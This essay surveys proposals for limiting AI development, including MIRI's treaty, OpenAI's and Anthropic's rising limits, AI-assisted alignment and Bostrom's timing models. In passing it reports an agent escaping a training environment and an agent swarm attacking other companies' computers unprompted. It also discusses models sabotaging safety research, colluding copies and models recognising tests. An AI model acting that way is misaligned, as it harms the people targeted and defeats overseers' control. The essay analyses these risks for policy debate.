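To detect cheating, each government would rely largely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously. As drafted, the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of itself, even if another member's spies had discovered cheating.

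A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the council found against it, members could demand closer monitoring, take away its chips or impose sanctions. As a last resort, or in an emergency, a single member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities if it had credible evidence that they were being used to build superintelligence, even if they belonged to a country that never signed. The member taking action would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

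Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They argue that threatened states would use force with or without explicit rules, and that such rules deter violations and make abuse less likely. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would have made no promise not to retaliate.

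#### Duration

The agreement would set a conditional ceiling on AI below AGI. It has no end date, and members would review it every three years. The conditions for lifting it remain open, but might include a safety field with years of success on alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that can last longer if five years isn't enough.

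### Stopping or slowing down

Some people who take these dangers seriously want to slow AI development rather than stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied by comparing AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Slowing to 50 isn't enough, he argued, because the car can still go over, so the driver has to stop.

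Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 50 had been too generous and 85 was closer. Anthropic had by then promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on better ones. He calculated that if AI escaped human control after six more generations, the waits would add 84 days (6 × 14). This criticism is fair to the promise but less fair to slowing down in general, because Amodei also wants rules that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days or longer.

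The analogy works best if the driver gets no warning. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so slowing down helps anyone who can see even a little way ahead. Much therefore depends on whether tests will reveal a dangerous ability early enough for developers to react. MIRI's arguments about prediction are reasons to doubt that they will.

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, also uses a car analogy, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. He sees the danger in the acceleration to come, whereas Häggström thinks AI is already moving dangerously fast.

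Häggström also wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't, because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. MIRI puts its hopes in a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, says a ban in one country would not be useful, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Six months would be worth little if nobody used them, but a leading company that gave up its business out of fear might do more than any essay to convince governments that the danger is real.

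### What stopping early would cost

The most immediate objection is that governments don't want this agreement. Scher and colleagues say so themselves, including when they published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until a crisis or surge of public support suddenly creates it. MIRI suggests starting with small steps, such as a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then sharing information, testing verification methods and finally agreeing to binding limits. Arms control has often developed this way, but the process is slow, and MIRI's case for stopping early assumes that time is short.

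Public opinion gives MIRI only limited support, since most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep to a treaty. That is probably right, but the difficulty is convincing leaders of the danger.

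The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the plan. Scher and colleagues call them "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend them as the only way to stop methods from improving. They hope the restrictions will do little damage outside AI, but chip factories use some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips, so a ban on better manufacturing could easily affect ordinary electronics. American law has a precedent for such restrictions. It treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, though whether that is constitutional remains unsettled.

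A government that tracks researchers and supervises data centres could also abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence and, through it, everything else. This reply should be most convincing to readers who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI, because a few people could rule this way only if they were able to control the superintelligence.

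Stopping might also be hard to reverse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI's recent progress depends on a huge flow of investment, and that a pause would probably frighten investors away and leave the field stagnant for a long time. That would be a disaster for anyone who, like wolajacy, thinks superintelligence is worth a moderate risk of extinction, but MIRI has much less reason to mind because it is prepared to wait for decades.

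The strongest objection to MIRI's proposal is that a halt could hinder safety research. Researchers need capable models as well as time, because they learn by experimenting on them and some problems may not appear in weaker ones. More capable models could also do part of the research. If an agreement collapsed after ten years, the world would be safer if researchers had spent those years studying better systems. Under a halt, they could still apply for exceptions and study existing models, which in late 2026 are far more capable than those MIRI had in mind when it wrote the draft. But they would have to work without the next generation of models, from which they may learn the most.

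Scher and colleagues answer that early AGI may not be able to solve the alignment problem quickly, and that a system more likely to solve it would also be more dangerous. They doubt that developers could justify trusting such a system, or get honest work out of one they didn't trust. Whether to stop now or later depends largely on whether AI can be capable enough to help substantially with alignment while still being weak enough for people to control. If it can, stopping now gives up the most useful tool safety researchers could have; otherwise, every further advance adds danger without bringing a solution closer. Nobody has shown which is true, and to find out by experiment, developers would have to go further than MIRI thinks safe.

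## The case for limits that rise as safety improves

OpenAI and Anthropic intend to go further than MIRI thinks safe, though more slowly than they could. Their leaders agree that people could lose control of a sufficiently capable AI. They think the safe level of capability depends on how well developers can monitor, secure and align their models, and they expect to get better at all three. They would therefore rather tie the limit to the safeguards than fix it at human level, which might be too high while safety research lags and needlessly low once it catches up.

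The idea dates from at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI's capabilities grow each year. An international agency would inspect the largest projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. The three men thought stopping the development of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year and more and more companies are trying. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. MIRI's draft agreement, which includes chip registers and restrictions on research, suggests that the surveillance needed would be nearly that extensive.

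By the summer of 2026, many people in the AI industry wanted at least the means to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Sutskever, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, though they didn't yet call for a slowdown. They wanted the option because they expected AI to start automating AI research and thought no company or country would hold back alone.

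### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, and want every leading company to make the same commitment.

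Supporters of this approach propose that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable. They also propose that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

Most arguments for a ceiling rest on the fear that AI will have the wrong goals, but Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

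If people want to stay in charge, an AI system that shares their aims should help them do so by explaining its plans and waiting for approval. But people couldn't follow the plans or distinguish an aligned system from one that only seemed aligned, so they would have to take its explanations on trust. In practice, they would keep control only as long as the system let them. Someone who only cares about good outcomes might accept that, but Altman and Brockman evidently don't.

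Their argument creates a problem for their own first principle. If perfect alignment isn't enough, confidence in alignment can't be a sufficient reason to raise the limit. People would also have to understand what the more capable system is doing. OpenAI's suggested first threshold fits this requirement better because it depends on whether people can still monitor what models do. That test could hold AI back for a long time, since monitoring may not improve as fast as the models.

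The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring models by how well they predict text, but don't say what the first limit should be. Constantin points out that they also don't specify who would check on the companies, or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, though Faisal finds no mention of a role for government. In a short commentary, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

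That criticism is too harsh on the principles but fair to the post as it stands, because nobody has set a limit for a company to exceed. There is some evidence that OpenAI means what it says. The company says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

### Amodei's case for slowing down

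In his September essay, Dario Amodei argues that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

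Two developments convinced Amodei that companies must now slow down. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been improving much faster, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, even if it was no worse aligned. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

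However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can make AI safe. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

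The case depends mostly on the claim that developers can make AI safe. If they can't, the benefits won't materialise, and it would hardly matter who built it first. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind.

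The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, accepts much of Amodei's reasoning but thinks his timetable is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement between the two would probably be necessary. The group would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

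Amodei and Lifland's group therefore disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of work would solve it, a moderate slowdown is enough and a long pause would sacrifice lives for little gain. If it takes ten years, superintelligence would arrive under Amodei's plan long before anyone knows how to control it. Nobody can reliably estimate how long the work will take, which is a reason to prefer rules that can become stricter if it goes badly.

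#### Five principles for a law

Amodei outlines a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
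- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would pace progress at the frontier as a whole.

He would also let the government block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting the law to be a minimum that individual states could exceed. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

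The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Companies have used AI for years on routine jobs such as filtering data, but Amodei calls it dangerous and ill-advised to let each model build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. To keep well short of that, he suggests requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to develop better ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

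If AI became so good at research that each model could design and train its successor almost instantly, a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would still limit them to about four to six a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would therefore matter most in the situation Amodei fears most. Its weak point is the word "significantly", because a company could try to progress through many small improvements, each too slight to trigger the wait.

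According to Lifland, Amodei thinks the pace of frontier AI development in general is better controlled by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety than by capping the computing power companies use for AI research. The AI Futures Project prefers the caps. To block a model, officials have to decide whether it is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that such decisions will inevitably be contested. This is a serious difficulty for any limit that rises as safety improves, since somebody has to be able to tell whether it has improved. A cap on computing power is cruder, but officials can enforce it without deciding whether a model is safe enough.

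### How much time Anthropic's steps gain

Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company won't start pretraining its next models until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Anthropic wants to improve the models' alignment and protect them better against theft, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. No incident prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior, to safety and security work.

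Amodei says the 14-day wait that Häggström criticised is an experiment and may become longer. For now it is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait he proposes for everyone.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group suspects this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts and make up most of the lost time. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it may be for Anthropic's position in the market.

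The group expects more from waiting periods, if companies keep to them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, a law on Amodei's terms would gain less than half of the extra year he hopes for, unless the agency extended the wait or other measures added more time.

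The six-week delay barely changes the forecast for when dangerous AI will arrive, but it will have been worthwhile if Anthropic's staff use the time to fix a flaw that would otherwise have ended up in the next model. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is happening, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies.

### Letting human-level AI do the safety research

A few extra months would help much more if AI could do years of safety research in that time. A more ambitious plan is therefore for developers to pause at about human level and use the models to work on aligning their successors.

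OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, but it lasted less than one. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The episode shows how easily a company can drop a long-term safety commitment, but it is little evidence of whether the plan could work, because OpenAI abandoned the team long before anyone had an AI capable of the job.

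The idea has outlasted the team. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it "AI for AI safety". In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he describes controlling AIs' motivations and options well enough that people can use the AIs' work to make the next generation safe.

Human level is a natural place to try this. A model well below it can't contribute much original research, and one far above it may be too dangerous to use. Developers could run many copies of a human-level model. Ten thousand copies working at the pace of a human researcher would do ten thousand years of work in a year, although that work would be less useful than the same amount done by different people, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. The copies would also have to compete for chips to run experiments and wait for those experiments to finish.

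Developers would have to keep those copies away from research on more capable AI, or the copies' work would end the stop. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small version of this restriction, since the company may use a new model for safety research during that time but not to improve the capabilities of future models. But safety research and capabilities research overlap. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and it also helped turn language models into a successful product.

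#### Can people check the work?

The plan depends on people being able to tell good safety research from bad. Suppose a human-level model proposes a method for aligning a much more capable one. The method could be wrong by accident. Epoch AI found that the leading models settle for first attempts, and a researcher who does that could easily produce work that looks convincing but is wrong. Or the model could be misaligned and leave a flaw in the method on purpose. In either case, people might discover the flaw only after they had built the more capable system.

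Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it all, because a computer could check each step. Nobody has a comparable program for checking the claim that a model will behave well in new situations, and researchers can't state that claim precisely enough for a computer to check it.

One reply is that people can test much of this research without understanding all of it. Researchers could secretly train a model to pursue a bad goal, then see whether a detection method designed by AI finds it. The Superalignment team planned tests like this. Such tests can expose inadequate methods, but a method that passes may find only the kinds of flaw that researchers know how to plant, and it may stop working on a model capable enough to recognise the test.

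AI could also help with the checking. An error is often easier to see once somebody has pointed it out, so one model could criticise another's work while a person judged the dispute. This would probably catch many accidental errors, but it is less reassuring about deliberate ones. Two copies of a misaligned model might protect each other, and a model from another company could miss the same errors if its developers had trained it in a similar way.

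A third possibility is that a supervisor can be less capable than the system it supervises. The Superalignment team tested this by training GPT-4 on the answers of a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model, reaching about the level of GPT-3.5, apparently because it could already do the tasks and the flawed answers were enough to show what was intended. The results were worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to real alignment work. GPT-4 also had no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment can't show what a model with its own aims would do.

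Carlsmith's approach requires less trust. He argues that an AI with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Developers would need a model that does honest research under supervision, with few opportunities to cause harm, rather than one they could trust with unlimited power. Its work would only have to make the next model safe enough for the same arrangement. This makes the task considerably easier, but it creates a long chain in which each generation depends on the last, and an unnoticed error could pass from one to the next.

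Lifland remains unconvinced, and calls the companies' plans for using AI in safety research "nebulous". The replies do seem to show that human-level AI could help a good deal, particularly with experiments that have clear results, but they don't show that it could finish the research quickly. If people have to check the important conclusions, the research can advance only as fast as they can check them, however many copies of the AI are at work. A stop at human level would then have to last for years, and a waiting period of 14 or even 90 days would be far too short to replace it.

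### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes limiting superintelligence to systems that far exceed people in particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy, but have restricted autonomy and remain under human control. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. Since it could keep improving itself, people would have to contain it forever, and every company and government would have to succeed.

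His main example is a Microsoft program for diagnosing illness. It correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors managed about 20% at best. A tool like this could save many lives and has no obvious way to take control of anything.

In Aguirre's terms, Suleyman would keep the intelligence and give up most of the generality and autonomy. Under Bostrom's definition, the result isn't superintelligence because it doesn't surpass people in virtually all domains. Someone who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* could support the medical program without contradiction.

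Such systems are harder to keep narrow than the example suggests. The diagnostic program works by directing general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's, so even this specialised product depends on general technology. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, which would require a very general system. That leaves limits on autonomy as the main restriction, and Microsoft's competitors are selling autonomy. Suleyman admits that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

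### A ceiling or a schedule

A limit that is certain to rise only determines when superintelligence gets built. To work as a ceiling, it must be able to stay where it is, perhaps permanently, if the conditions for raising it aren't met. The proposals differ a lot in whether they allow for this.

| Limit | What lifts or loosens it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Better safeguards and more capable people | Not specified |
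| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The passage of time | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | Enough progress on security and alignment by January | Anthropic |
| The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law | The passage of time, unless an agency extends it | A government agency |
| Amodei's proposed power to block a model | A finding that the risk is acceptable | The government |
| Suleyman's limit on autonomy | Nothing | Not specified |

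The waiting periods end on a fixed date even if researchers have learned nothing in the meantime, although an agency could make the legal version stricter. The power to block a model could work as a real ceiling if officials were willing to keep refusing some of the most valuable companies in the world. Only Suleyman's limit is permanent. In *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, a shorter version of his essay, he writes that AI must "forever" remain subordinate to humanity, though he would let its abilities within a field grow indefinitely.

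OpenAI's proposal could be either a ceiling on AI development or permission to continue it. A promise never to build superintelligence at the cost of human control is a ceiling, and so is a test that models might fail for decades. But *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits "can increase over time", and until someone sets the first limit, developers can treat the proposal as permission.

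It also matters who judges the safeguards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that its safeguards are good enough. Amodei's proposed law partly addresses this by having the government decide whether they are, but under the steps Anthropic has already taken, the company still decides.

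A rising limit then differs from Aguirre's conditional ceiling mostly in what happens when people dispute the evidence. His ceiling would stay in place, whereas under a rising limit companies would probably take the next step unless someone had the power to stop them. A government could remove much of this difference by demanding strong evidence and refusing permission whenever the evidence was unclear. But even a strict rising limit wouldn't satisfy people who want AGI but never superintelligence, because it would allow superintelligence as soon as developers could show that it was safe.

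## The case for building superintelligence

Some people would build superintelligence before anyone could show that it was safe. They can accept that it is dangerous and still hold this view, because they think a world without superintelligence is dangerous too, and that a lasting limit on AI would prevent anyone from escaping that danger.

Advocates of superintelligence make three claims that are easy to confuse: AI far above human level would bring very large benefits, people die while the world waits for it, and it would protect humanity from other threats. Someone can believe in the benefits and still be content to wait fifty years. The deaths are a reason to hurry only if weaker AI couldn't prevent them, and the value of protection depends on how bad the other threats are. Many advocates also argue that a rival would build superintelligence anyway, but that is a reason to doubt that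 a limit at human level would last, not to want superintelligence.

### What people hope to gain

In 2023 OpenAI predicted that superintelligence would lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today". It pointed to early signs of this in education, creative work and personal productivity, but progress in these areas doesn't obviously require AI that surpasses all humans.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom hopes superintelligence will let doctors regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, kill every cell of a tumour without side effects, and restore old people to youthful health. He also expects it to help leaders avoid wars and to counter new bioweapons.

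Even some opponents accept that a ban would give up something valuable. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with genetically engineered geniuses to guide the process.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how much humanity loses by developing advanced technology late. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the region could hold 10²³ people at a time, and humanity would lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delayed settling the region.

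That sounds like an argument for reckless speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Delay loses a little of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last at least a billion years, then

1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years,

so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Nobody has proposed a pause remotely that long. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore put safety far ahead of speed.

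This supports stopping at human level for a very long time, but not permanently. Bostrom defined an existential disaster as extinction or anything else that permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become. If people could never settle other stars without superintelligence, a permanent ban might itself be such a disaster.

The argument also depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about people already alive would have to weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, a trade-off he worked out 23 years later.

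### The calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease certainly will in time. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

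Suppose a person expects to live L more years without superintelligence and B years if it goes well, and p is the chance that building it kills everyone immediately. Building it now gives more expected years of life when

(1 − p) × B > L.

Bostrom sets L at 40, roughly the gap between the global life expectancy of 73 and the median age of a little over 30. For B, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. Then

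(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 97%.

On these numbers, a project with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

Bostrom doesn't recommend that gamble, and he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. The 97% limit comes almost entirely from assuming 1,400 more years of life. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy to 60 years, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%. The simple version also values a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of about 44%, or about 72% if life with superintelligence were also twice as good. The limit depends too much on these assumptions for anyone to take the 97% literally, but all the figures are far above the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues consider enough to justify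 a halt.

### When waiting makes superintelligence safer

Humanity can also build superintelligence later, once safety research has lowered p. Suppose p is 50% today and ten years of research would lower it to 10%. With an average of 40 years left, a person has about a 78% chance of surviving those ten years in Bostrom's model. Building now gives

0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years,

and waiting gives

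0.78 × 0.9 × 1,400 ≈ 980,

plus about nine years of life in the meantime. Waiting is clearly better. If ten years of research only lowered p to 45%, waiting would give about 610 years in total and building now would be better. The break-even point is a fall to about 37%.

Bostrom calculates the best wait for many combinations of risk and progress. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discount for future years:

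| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk if built now | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and research progresses steadily but not quickly. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile.

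These waits can end while superintelligence is still very dangerous. If the risk of disaster, p, falls by 10% a year, then under the formula the launch comes when p reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would lower p by about two percentage points, but that year's ordinary deaths would cancel out the gain.

If future generations count, much longer delays are justified. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, cutting the risk from 19% to 18% is worth a delay of millions of years, and cutting it from 50% to 45% is easily worth ten years. The two papers are consistent because Bostrom asks in *Astronomical Waste* what is best for everyone who might ever live, and in the other what is best for people alive now. How long to wait depends largely on which of these groups governments should care about.

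### A short pause near human level

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from any pause afterwards. He assumes safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study the real system and use its help. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% over the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

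If AGI were available today and the slower middle rate applied, the best pause would last about 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. If AGI is still years away, the best plan is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI sooner than expected and then pausing.

He would therefore stop close to where Aguirre would, but for months or years rather than until the world agrees to continue. In his model, a pause of 1.3 years roughly halves the risk, so humanity would go ahead with a risk of about 10% if it began at 20%, or about 25% if it began at 50%. He also assumes a burst of safety progress after AGI. If safety research were as slow as Lifland's group expects, there would be much less reason to hurry towards AGI.

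If researchers can test the system, adjusting the length of a pause to the results is better than fixing it in advance. Bostrom also models a series of imperfect tests, in which developers go ahead sooner after passes and wait longer after failures. This policy resembles a rising limit, although he would accept far more risk than OpenAI or Anthropic say they would.

He lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a laboratory that waits has more computing power when it resumes.

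A short pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are neither old nor sick, a few more decades of waiting will suit them. By then, younger people may have replaced them and have the same reason to wait. This is a good argument for deciding in advance what would end a pause, though not for ending it while the risk is still 19%.

### Who may take the risk

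No individual could opt out of superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that Bostrom's analysis leaves the decision to a planner and ignores what the patient wants. Häggström agrees in *Full speed ahead!*. He says that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life.

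People's interests also conflict. Suppose building now carries a 50% risk of death, and building in ten years carries a 45% risk. A healthy 20-year-old will almost certainly live through the ten years, and does slightly better by waiting. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year has only a 35% chance of living that long, so waiting cuts their chance of benefiting from 50% to 19%. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore move faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time. But the 20-year-old would then have to accept a higher risk of death for their sake.

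Nobody has asked dying people whether they accept a limit on AI, either. Still, by ordinary moral standards, exposing people to a new danger is harder to justify than failing to rescue them from an old one. Adding up expected years ignores this difference, and it ignores who gets the years. If superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 56 years, enough to pass Bostrom's simple test. The same outcome fails once he assumes, more realistically, that each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many.

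The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. Another critic in the discussion feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If servitude were as bad as success would be good, a 10% chance of servitude would cancel a 10% chance of success.

Bostrom replied that he sees this way of valuing lives as only one part of a more plausible view. He thinks governments already care much more about their living citizens than about people in the distant future. That is a fair description of governments, but most living people also want humanity to continue after them, and the calculation gives that wish no weight.

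### Protection from other dangers

Superintelligence might also prevent disasters unrelated to AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues arguments from debates about AI risk, records five speakers who thought it would deal with threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines the stronger claim that people need to solve only alignment now, because an aligned superintelligence could then solve everything else.

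This argument can persuade people who care about all future generations, since other threats could also end humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk that builds up each year from other causes with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile for about 22 years, until the risk from superintelligence is just under 1%. If the other threats were greater, the wait would be shorter. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that selfish people would accept a much higher one.

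Human-level AI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build bioweapons or by raising the stakes between rival powers. Bostrom thinks this is more likely than a quick fall in death rates. This is a serious problem with stopping at human level, because the world would have to live with those dangers for as long as the halt lasted.

People could also get better at managing the risks of existing AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the danger during a pause shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. If it fell by about 5% a month, a 12-month pause would carry only as much total danger as nine months at the initial rate. A long pause is much easier to defend if researchers spend it making existing AI safe.

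Protection from badly built AI is a weaker argument for building superintelligence. A well-aligned superintelligence could probably defend people against a hostile one better than anything else could, but there would be no hostile superintelligence if AI everywhere were kept at human level. The argument therefore applies only if that limit is likely to fail.

### How much human-level AI could deliver

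People who stop at human level would still have human-level AI, so the comparison should be with their life expectancy rather than today's. Call it H. On Bostrom's numbers, superintelligence is then worth the risk when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > H.

If human-level AI raised life expectancy to 700 years, the highest worthwhile risk would be 50%. At 1,260 years it would be 10%, and at the full 1,400 no risk would be worth taking to live longer. The argument that delay leads to deaths therefore depends on how much medical progress requires superintelligence.

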